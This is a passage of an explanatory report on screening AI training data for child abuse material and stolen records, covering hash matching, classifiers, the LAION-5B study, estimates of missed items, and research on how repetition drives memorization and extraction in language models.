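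A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. PDQ, a free tool from Meta, shrinks the picture, keeps the broad pattern of light and dark, and records it in 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half of those bits, while two versions of one photograph usually differ in only a few. The user sets a cutoff, often around 30 bits, and counts any pair that differs by less as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which child protection bodies have long used, also compares images by their visual pattern. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, lists PDQ alongside NCMEC's hash lists and the Internet Watch Foundation's matching service for small companies.

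Heavy cropping, mirroring or pasting a picture into a collage can push it past the cutoff. Raising the cutoff catches more of these copies but also flags more lawful pictures. A bigger problem is that the lists are incomplete. ROOST, which builds free online safety tools, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly made material cannot match any existing hash. Old material that no custodian has found yet cannot match one either.

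### Searching beyond the list

Nearest-neighbour search can find unlisted images by starting from confirmed hits. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. A program then retrieves the images whose embeddings are closest to that of a known abuse image. These can include other pictures from the same series, or a copy cropped too heavily for a perceptual hash to match. Many of the retrieved images will be lawful pictures with a similar setting or pose, so a custodian has to check them. The search will miss abuse images that resemble no confirmed hit.

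A classifier is a model that estimates from the image alone how likely it is to be CSAM. Some classifiers were trained on real abuse images under a custodian's control, while others rely on indirect signals such as a person's apparent age. A Tech Policy Press article on child safety tools warns that the indirect kind misses material that doesn't fit its signals. It adds that a safety engineer choosing a product usually can't find out which kind a vendor sells, let alone how much it misses.

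Text is harder to check. Thorn sells classifiers that look for signs of child exploitation in text, but no comparable hash list exists for stolen medical records or leaked documents. A classifier can't help much with these either, because a stolen hospital letter reads like any other hospital letter. Searching for "top secret" finds marked documents, but also many novels and news stories. A custodian could in principle hash the stolen records, but short ones would be easy to recover from their hashes. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so anyone with the list could hash all billion possibilities and see which ones match. The custodian would have to keep the list secret and run the comparison itself, or use cryptography that hides the list.

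Even a perfect list of exact passages would not be enough for text because, as Liu and colleagues found, a model can learn a passage from near-duplicates.

### The LAION-5B study

The best-known search of this kind is Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), which combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Tech Policy Press that the work began around September 2023, after an outside party reported problematic content in LAION-5B and could not get anyone to act. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

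LAION-5B contains links and captions, while the images stay on the websites that host them, so Thiel could search the dataset without downloading any images. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Thiel first took links that LAION's own classifier had labelled "not safe for work" and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft online service that scanned the linked images for known abuse material. Thiel also compared embeddings that came with the dataset to look for further images.

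Custodians did what the researchers could not lawfully do. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content. They reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could. The known images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so a developer could not have avoided them by leaving out a few notorious websites.

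404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to Slashdot's summary of that report. The other 2,218 may include lawful pictures as well as abuse images that nobody could check.

The 1,008 validated abuse images in LAION-5B amount to about one in every five million images, and the true figure is probably higher. Links to images that LAION's classifier had rated safe were not sent to PhotoDNA, so it would have missed any abuse images among them, though another method might still have found them. PhotoDNA also recognises only images that have already been listed. An online service cannot scan a picture that has since gone offline, even though a developer may have downloaded it and trained on it a year earlier.

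LAION took its datasets down in December 2023, saying that it wanted to be sure they were safe before republishing them. Thiel's report advised anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or "work with intermediaries to clean the material" (Fortune, 2023). Thiel also suggested that reputable platforms stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION put a cleaned version online in 2024 with thousands of links removed. The cleaned version helped developers who had not yet downloaded the data, but it did not change any model already trained on the old version.

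Because each developer downloads from the links at a different time, two companies that used LAION-5B may have trained on somewhat different pictures. Checking the public index therefore shows only roughly what went into a particular model. A developer can check more accurately by computing hashes and embeddings of every file on arrival and keeping them after deleting the files. It can then repeat the search for years as custodians add to their lists. A developer without these records can search only the index, whose links may no longer lead to the same pictures.

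### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI (2026) published the first model card for a CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026. A model card describes how a model works and how well it performs. OpenAI released the card with a new image classifier, which vetted organisations can use free of charge. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases. The classifier also signals separately whether an abuse image may be AI-generated.

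The most important figures are the detection rates for children of different racial groups. In OpenAI's tests, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in other vendors' classifiers, but nobody can check because those vendors publish no comparable figures. They also point out that US racial categories are a poor measure of what a child looks like in a picture.

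According to ROOST's summary, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST calls the card a milestone. It is also a launch partner, since the classifier works with its review tool Coop, but the limits it reports are unfavourable to the classifier.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users upload, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. This improvement in precision (the share of flags that are correct) saves reviewers a lot of work, but someone screening training data cares more about the images the tool misses. Among the companies that tried the classifier early, fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence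 flags as new CSAM, and SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

A figure like fal's would not apply to web data, where abuse images are probably much rarer than in a stream of suspicious uploads. A classifier that wrongly flags one lawful image in a thousand would flag about five million lawful images in a collection of five billion. If the collection held 5,000 abuse images, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, even if the classifier found them all.

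False positives matter less for training data than on a social network. Nobody loses an account when a developer deletes a harmless picture, and a model trained on 99.9% of the data will be about as good as one trained on all of it. A developer can therefore use a much more sensitive setting than a platform would and delete everything the classifier flags. However, OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so a developer would first have to decide what to do with several million flags.

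### How many items are left?

If a collection has N images, a share π of them are prohibited, and the screen catches a share c of those, then the expected number left after screening is

R = N × π × (1 − c)

Five billion images with one prohibited item per million contain 5,000. A screen that catches 95% of them leaves about 250.

The one per million and the 95% are both assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to each. The validated finds in LAION-5B amount to 0.2 per million, which is a lower bound. A classifier's overall catch rate depends on the mix of prohibited images. If 30% of them showed Black children, and the classifier caught 61% of those and 87% of the rest, it would catch 79% overall. The table shows how many prohibited items would remain in five billion images under different assumptions.

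| Prohibited items per million | Total before screening | Left if the screen catches 80% | Left if it catches 95% | Left if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 250 |

These assumptions are all fairly reasonable, and the results range from 10 to 5,000.

The developer can narrow the range by using the number of confirmed items that the screen found, H. Since H is about N × π × c, the number left is about

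R = H × (1 − c) / c

and the prevalence drops out. Take the 1,008 validated images in LAION-5B. If the search caught 90% of what was there, it missed about 112. If it caught half, it missed another 1,008, and if it caught a tenth, it missed about 9,000. A long list of removed items may sound like evidence of a thorough search, but without a catch rate it is mainly evidence that the data had a problem.

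Finding nothing can be strong evidence if the catch rate, c, is known to be high. By a standard statistical rule, zero finds means with 95% confidence that the expected number of finds was below about three. The expected number of missed items is then below 3 × (1 − c) / c, which is 0.16 when c is 95%. A search could therefore nearly settle the matter for a modest collection of licensed photographs. For a scrape of five billion web images, zero finds would more likely mean that the screen was broken. For stolen records, where c is unknown and may be close to zero, finding nothing is very weak evidence.

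Even if 250 items remained, the model would not necessarily have memorized all of them. Models memorize repeated examples far more readily, and a screen that misses a picture usually misses its exact duplicates too. The 250 items could therefore be five pictures with 50 copies each, which would be much more worrying than 250 different pictures.

### Measuring the catch rate

Measuring c takes a set of prohibited items, so the developer needs help from a custodian that already holds some. The developer sends the custodian its complete screen, including the cutoffs and any step that resizes images first. The custodian runs the screen on its items and reports only the share that the screen caught. If the screen caught 950 out of 1,000, the true rate for items of that kind is probably between 93.5% and 96%, which in the example above would leave between 190 and 330 items undetected.

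The custodian's choice of test items matters more than their number. If the custodian tests a hash screen on images from its own list, the screen will catch nearly all of them, but the result won't show how well it catches unlisted material. A fairer test would freeze the list on some date and use images that were already online by then but that the custodian confirmed only later. The test set should also include the cropped and re-encoded versions found online, and the custodian should report results separately for groups that the screen may handle badly, such as very young children.

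Research on a lawful task, detecting any image of a child, however innocent, shows how much a measured catch rate can depend on the test set. One evaluation found that commercial tools detected at most 75.3% of such images. Another reported 99.0%, but it tested only pictures whose captions contained words like "children" and "family", and it did not count drawings. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) later tested more than 20 methods on 10,000 hand-labelled pictures, including drawings and partial views of bodies, and the best method caught 93.9%.

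That method used an open vision model, LLaVA, to judge whether a picture showed a child, and also searched the caption for 556 words and phrases. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, partly because it matched strings inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". On a second dataset, the best method caught 92.4% of the pictures of children by combining a commercial image tool with a language model that read the captions. Checking billions of images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though running many computers in parallel would shorten this.

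Another approach estimates how many abuse images remain by comparing the results of two screens, and it needs a custodian only to confirm what they flag. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose a hash screen finds 3,000 images, a classifier finds 4,000, and 2,400 appear in both sets. The classifier has caught 80% of the images the hash screen found. If it catches 80% of all abuse images, there are 5,000 in total. The two screens together found 4,600, so about 400 remain. The estimate assumes that the screens miss images independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult images, more than 400 remain.

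A custodian could also check a random sample of the images that passed the screen, but prohibited images are too rare for this to be practical. If 250 remained among five billion, the custodian would have to check about 60 million images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### What filtering does to the model

Creţu and colleagues also tested what a model can do after a developer has filtered its training data. They used their best practical detector to remove images of children from two public datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, then trained image generators from scratch on the original and filtered data. They could not lawfully or ethically test whether the generators would produce CSAM, so they tested a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines two things that a model may have learned separately, and human raters can judge whether a picture shows it. Redmiles,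 a co-author, described early results from these experiments in 2025.

Filtering made pictures of children wearing glasses only slightly harder to generate. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one, a user needed 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts. The children in the pictures also looked six to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models.

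The filter missed many images of children, which partly explains the result. An estimated 9,800 remained in CC3M and nearly 519,000 in LAION-Face, and some of those children presumably wore glasses. This experiment alone therefore can't show that a model will combine two concepts it has never seen together.

In a second, closer test, Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character, Sprigatito, that did not exist when the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 attempts, combining the new character with what it had learned about glasses from its original data. Combining them was harder when the team gave the character a scrambled name and retrained only the part of the model that draws. The model could then draw the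 character in a forest but could not reliably add glasses.

A model might therefore still be able to make new abuse images even if every abuse image were removed from its training data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection when users can use a model only through a company's service, and none when they can download the weights and train the model further.

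Filtering a whole category may be more useful against memorization than against misuse. A program that removes pictures of children doesn't rely on a custodian's list, so it should also remove many unlisted abuse images. If it caught 94% of the 250 items left over in the earlier example, 15 would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because if one program fails to recognize that a person in a picture is a child, another is likely to fail too.

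The same idea can work for text, which lacks hash lists. A developer who can't tell stolen medical records from lawful ones can drop everything that looks like a medical record, but the model then learns less about whatever that category contains. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used removed about 27% of each dataset, and when prompted for a mother, the filtered models generated images of noticeably older women.

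## How likely is a rare item to be memorized?

Even a careful search of a web-scale dataset can leave a few hundred prohibited items behind, and many of them may occur only once or twice. In experiments, language models seldom reproduce a text verbatim after seeing it so few times. In theory, however, accurate learning can require a model to memorize rare and unusual examples, which may include an abuse image or a leaked report. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the theory is about memorizing labels and the experiments are about reproducing whole texts.

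### Why accurate learning can require memorization

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, each photographed in close-up, in foliage and in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A dataset will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

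Suppose a classifier's training data contains a single picture of an unusual kind of heron. If about one picture in n is of this kind, where n is the number of training pictures, more will probably turn up later, and memorizing the label will help to classify them. If the kind is much rarer than that, memorizing the label has almost no benefit. One picture is not enough to tell which case applies, so a classifier can memorize the useful labels only if it memorizes the useless ones too.

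Feldman measures this as counterfactual memorization applied to a label: how much likelier the model is to predict the label because that one example was in its training data. Feldman then proves a lower bound on the error of any algorithm that fails to fit its singletons:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × E[number of singletons the model gets wrong]

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

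Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has exactly one example in the data. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation, and each one that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. A model that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. For comparison, the lowest possible error in this setting with ten classes is about 15%.

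The theorem is about memorizing labels. A label for one of ten classes carries less than four bits of information, and a classifier can memorize that a picture is labeled "heron" without storing anything that could be used to redraw the picture. For a language model, however, the labels are the next tokens, so memorizing every label in a passage amounts to memorizing the passage. But memorizing a label improves accuracy only if it helps the model predict later examples of the same kind. The digits of one patient's record number help predict only other copies of that number, so a model gains little from memorizing them unless the record is repeated.

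*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic result that highly accurate learning on long-tailed data requires memorizing singletons. A 2021 paper by Brown and colleagues shows that some tasks require a model to memorize even irrelevant information about its training examples. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a model memorizes only the label of a rare item. It also doesn't show that any particular large model stores such items, because real models need not come close to the lowest possible error.

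The evidence for Feldman's argument comes mostly from classifiers. Differentially private training prevents a model from memorizing individual labels, and Feldman cites an experiment in which it cut accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 92.8% to 82.7%. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) noted that it was still unclear whether long-tailed data was related to memorization in modern deep learning. Studies of image classifiers have since found that memorizing noisy labels helps with rare cases. However, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) points out that the texts language models memorize verbatim are "neither long-tail nor noisy".

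Feldman also shows that the average amount of label memorization equals the generalization gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. This gap is probably small for a language model that goes through its data about once. Consistent with this, *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests for whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing on the Pythia models. But the average can be near zero even when a model has strongly memorized a few items, and those are the items the developer is worried about.

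### Can a model memorize a text it saw once?

Two papers from 2022 shaped later research on repetition, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues) found that memorization increases with the number of times a sequence is duplicated, the size of the model and the length of the prefix. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal and colleagues) found a strong relationship between how often a sequence occurs in the data and how often the model regenerates it.

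Most early evidence came from duplicates that were already in the data. Text that occurs often also tends to be simple, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity causes the memorization. Puzzlingly, models also reproduced some passages that seemed to occur only once.

Huang and colleagues studied these cases in Pythia 6.9B, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They sampled a million passages and found that the model had memorized about 9,000 of them, meaning that a prompt of at most 32 tokens made it produce the next 32. They estimated that about 94% of a subset of 2,500 memorized passages occurred at least once per five million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole training set.

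They read through the remaining 6% and found four explanations:

- 54% followed a template, such as standard program code, with the variable part usually given in the prompt.
- 21% had variants elsewhere in the data with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact search had missed. One was a Bible verse.
- 17% continued an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list.
- 8% combined common phrases in a way that the prompt specified.

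In many cases, a version of the model saved before it reached the passage could already produce it or something close to it.

Huang and colleagues also directly tested how much a model memorizes from a single exposure. They took Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters partway through training, inserted a new text into one batch, and trained for 200 steps. The models memorized less of the text when the batch contained more examples. With 128 examples per batch, the larger model could recite at most about 12 consecutive tokens, averaged over 16 texts. Pythia's real training used batches of 1,024 and about half the learning rate, so the model would normally memorize even less from one exposure. They conclude that a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after a single exposure.

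This is good evidence about long passages but weaker evidence about short secrets, since a phone number can fit into 12 tokens. But the recited tokens came from ordinary prose, much of which a model can predict without having memorized it. When Huang and colleagues shuffled each text's tokens, the models could recite only about 5 of them, whatever the batch size. The finding also may not hold for the largest current models, since memorization increases with model size.

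Strangeness alone does not make a text easier to memorize. With repeated exposure, the models memorized the original texts better than the shuffled ones at all but one of the training stages tested. But shuffled tokens are a poor proxy for a stolen hospital letter, which consists mostly of standard phrases plus a name and a diagnosis. Huang and colleagues found that models reconstruct memorized passages partly from their general knowledge of language, and that a model that had never seen the passage could predict about a quarter of the tokens. A model might therefore need to store only the letter's private details, which are the part that does harm.

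### Model size and corpus size

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models to separate the effects of repetition, model size and corpus size. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, one model trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. They randomly chose which texts to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and which to leave out. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

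The table shows results for the largest model in the study, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text is more predictable to the model than a similar text that was not in its training data. A value of 0.5 means no detectable trace, and 1 means the inserted text is always more predictable.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
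|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This method can barely detect the trace left by one copy, while the trace left by 64 copies is unmistakable. A model can carry a detectable trace of a passage without being able to reproduce it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more predictable, but exact reproduction became noticeably more frequent only at 16 copies.

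When items were duplicated the same number of times, larger models memorized more, and models trained on a corpus five times larger memorized less. Wei and colleagues call this second effect dilution, and conclude that the risk depends on how often an item occurs relative to the size of the corpus. But they compared only two corpus sizes, which isn't enough to establish that the ratio is all that matters. Developers also can't count on dilution, because a larger web scrape will probably contain more copies of the item, and developers usually train larger models on larger corpora.

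How much an attacker can extract also depends on what they already know. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply missing details from a biography with close to 100% accuracy once it had seen 16 copies, but only when given the earlier part of the text. It did much worse when given only the person's name. It also memorized some kinds of detail, such as email addresses and occupations, differently from others, so failing to extract one fact from a record does not show that the model has not memorized the rest.

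Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. In a further set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during certain stages. The finished model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the same copies were spread throughout. A developer with a record of the order of the training data can therefore look up when a contaminated file was last used. If it was last used early in training, that is evidence that the model has not memorized it, although the experiment used small models and different kinds of text.

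### Repeating a private value up to 50 times

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gives each example much more weight. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on about 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers as canaries (harmless examples planted to measure memorization), each repeated 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the output contained it.

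The table compares ordinary training with clipping, which limits how much any one example can change the weights in a single step. It shows the share of values extracted, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
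| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, clipped | 0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| VaultGemma-1B, clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |

Training made three passes through the data, so even a value with one copy had three exposures. The values differed between copy counts, which could have distorted the comparison, so Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 values at each count. The extraction rate rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

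Clipping delayed extraction in LLaMA and Gemma-2, but Gemma-3 did worse with it. Once a value had 50 copies, clipping made little difference for any model, which makes sense because it limits the effect of each exposure but not the total effect of 50.

A third arm used DP-SGD, which applies random noise as well as clipping, at ε = 5. The models reproduced none of the values in 9,600 attempts, counting every model, run and number of copies, even when each value was tried with ten random outputs. But part of this protection may have come from the models learning less overall. On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing would achieve, and LLaMA's fell from 79% to 47%. Gemma-2 is more persuasive evidence of protection, because it reproduced none of the values and still scored 74%, down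 from 87%.

Finding no reproduced values at one copy does not rule out memorization. Each model was tested on 200 different single-copy values, so even if it reproduced none, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The rate also depends heavily on the training settings. When Noor and colleagues chose settings separately for each model to get the best performance, Gemma-3 reproduced an average of 29.8% of single-copy values, with large differences between runs, and 93.6% of ten-copy values. Under the matched settings, it had reproduced 0% and 1.1%.

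### Does removing duplicates help?

If repetition causes memorization, removing duplicates from the data should reduce it. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested this on 500 documents from the Pile, each containing a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave the model the text before the identifier, sampled 32 continuations, and checked whether any contained the identifier. An identifier counted only if the model did not also produce it after an unrelated text, to exclude strings that the model produces regardless of the prompt.

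The share of identifiers reproduced by this standard rose steadily with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 16.6% for Pythia 6.9B. The latter is far higher than the 0.9% of passages that Huang and colleagues found a model of the same size had memorized, but an identifier is much shorter than 32 tokens, and Maricato allowed 32 attempts. The control also does not rule out that some of the addresses could be guessed from the preceding text.

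Maricato then compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B, one trained on the original Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The first reproduced 12.8% of the identifiers and the second 14.0%. Without the control for common strings, both models reproduced the same 77 identifiers, only the first reproduced another 9, and only the second reproduced another 13. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

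Removing duplicates may still help despite this result. A sample of 500 documents is too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. Removing duplicates also cut the corpus from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. Both models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the model trained on the smaller corpus went through its data about one and a half times, which may have cancelled the benefit. The filter also removed near-duplicate documents but not strings repeated across different documents, so an email address at the bottom of 40 different messages would remain in all 40.

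A developer therefore can't conclude from deduplication that an item occurs only once in the corpus. Deduplication also reduces memorization, but that doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the item.

### Why the true count is hard to know

Every estimate so far depends on the duplication count, which a developer almost never knows for a prohibited item. A search with a custodian's hashes can undercount copies, because heavily cropped or mirrored ones may not match. Material on a custodian's list may well have circulated for some time before it was added, so a web scrape could contain several versions of it.

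Altered copies can count towards memorization. In one of the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced repeated biographies with differently worded versions of the same facts, and the models still learned the private details. When an attacker knew only the person's name and the number of versions was high, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled those details better than the one trained on identical copies. Paraphrases may not help a model recite the original wording of a stolen medical record, but they can still help it learn the facts, which matter more than the wording.

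Translations may also count as copies, more so in more capable models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient for each of 1,000 web texts, which is the direction in which training on that text would move the weights. They compared it with the gradient for an altered version of the text, such as one with some words dropped or a translation into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, the gradients depended mainly on surface features such as the language, so those for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, a text and its translation had similar gradients.

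Kazdan and colleagues also compared about 190 million documents from a corpus that had already been deduplicated. As they sampled more of the corpus, each document's nearest neighbour became more similar to it, and beyond about ten million documents this happened faster than the trend in smaller samples had predicted. Large corpora therefore contain more texts with nearly the same meaning than smaller samples suggest, and large models are the most likely to treat those texts as repeats. The paper did not measure extraction, so we don't know how much a translation helps a model reproduce the original. A cropped photograph plausibly reinforces the full version in a similar way, but the experiments covered only text and don't show by how much.

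Repeated passes over the data multiply the effect of these copies. Developers often train on some of their data more than once, and the deduplicated Pythia models are a modest example, with one and a half passes. If a photograph has ten exact copies and forty crops, and each crop has half the effect of an exact copy, each pass has the same effect as training on 30 exact copies, but a search that recognises only one of these files would give a count of one.

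### Can a curve for ordinary text be extended?

Since the developer can't test the prohibited item itself, the obvious course is to measure how extraction rises with repetition for lawful material and read off the answer. The results for ordinary training in the study by Noor and colleagues make it possible to check how well this works. They lie close to an S-shaped curve:

p(k) = 1 / (1 + (h/k)^s)

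Here k is the number of copies, p(k) is the share of values extracted, h is the number of copies at which half the values are extracted, and s is the steepness of the curve. Fitting the curve to LLaMA's results at 5 and 10 copies gives h = 8.3 and s = 3.2. The fitted curve predicts 94.3% at 20 copies, close to the measured 94.7%. So for one model and one type of data, a curve fitted to two points can predict the others well.

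A curve fitted to one model can be badly wrong for another model of the same size, even with the same private values and training settings. LLaMA's curve predicts that Gemma-3 will reproduce 64% of the values with ten copies, but the measured figure was 1.1%. The curve fitted to Gemma-3's own results has an h of about 43. Zhang and Emami (2026) found in *Memory Dial* that changing only the training objective, with the data and architecture fixed, also changes how much a model recalls of the examples it has seen.

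Estimates based on one kind of data can also be wrong for another. In the Hubble results, interpolating between the measured points suggests that biographies with 4 copies leave about as strong a trace as book passages with 8 or 9. Part of the difference may arise because the biographies follow a template, which makes small changes in predictability easier to detect. A curve fitted to book passages would understate the trace left by biographies and overstate the trace left by shuffled text, which models memorize less readily than ordinary prose.

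The largest gap is between prose and computer code. In Maricato's test, Pythia 6.9B reproduced 12.1% of the identifiers that followed prose and 35.8% of those that followed code. When Maricato tested whether Pythia 2.8B could recover whole continuations, training on a text raised the share recovered by 44 percentage points for code but by less than 1.5 for prose. Duplication probably explains much of this gap, since code is the most heavily duplicated material in the Pile. But a developer with a prohibited item wouldn't know how often it was duplicated either, and would make the same mistake.

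None of these curves comes from an image generator, although a separate study of rare and duplicated pictures, discussed in the next section, gives some idea of how image generators behave. For CSAM, a developer would have to extend a curve from lawful photographs to unlawful ones, and only a custodian could check the result. There is also no reliable way to predict which items a model will memorize. Biderman and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Noor and colleagues found that standard memorization scores poorly predicted which of their values a model would output.

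### Counted once, present thirty times

Miscounting the copies of an item can distort the estimate even more than using the wrong curve. The steepness s is close to 3 in all four models, so while extraction is still rare, doubling the number of copies multiplies the chance of extraction by about eight. The table compares the measured result for one copy with the expected result for thirty. Noor and colleagues did not test thirty copies, so the middle column gives their results for 20 and 50, and the last column gives an estimate for thirty from a curve fitted to each model.

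| Model, ordinary training | Measured at 1 copy | Measured at 20 and 50 copies | Estimated at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 94.7% and 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 94.0% and 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 7.7% and 61.7% | 24% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 6.3% and 45.8% | 17% |

A developer who counted one copy of an item would conclude that a model like LLaMA had almost certainly not memorized it. If there were actually thirty copies, the model almost certainly would have memorized it. If thirty is instead the total number of exposures over three passes, the right comparison is with the results for ten copies, where LLaMA reproduced 64% of the values and VaultGemma reproduced none.

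Miscounting even a few items can matter. Suppose 1,000 prohibited items remain in the data and the developer believes that each occurs once. On LLaMA's curve, about one of them would be extractable. If 10 of the 1,000 actually occur thirty times each, about 11 would be extractable, and nearly all of those would be miscounted items.

These percentages come from small models after three passes over a small dataset, and they would be different for a large model trained on the web. The steep rise is probably more general, since the Hubble models also went from a faint trace of memorization at one copy to an unmistakable one at 64. An upper limit on the number of copies of a rare item, including altered copies, is therefore more useful than a best guess. If a developer can show that an item had at most two copies, both early in a single pass, the experiments give good reason to think that the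 model can't recite it at length. They give much weaker reason to think so if the developer knows only that its search found one copy.

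## What does a failed attempt at extraction show?

A developer who doesn't know how many copies of an item were in the training data can still test whether the model reproduces it. If the model doesn't, it may not have memorized the item, or the developer may have used the wrong prompt, the wrong settings or too few attempts. Successful extractions therefore give a lower bound on what a model has memorized, but failures alone don't give an upper bound.

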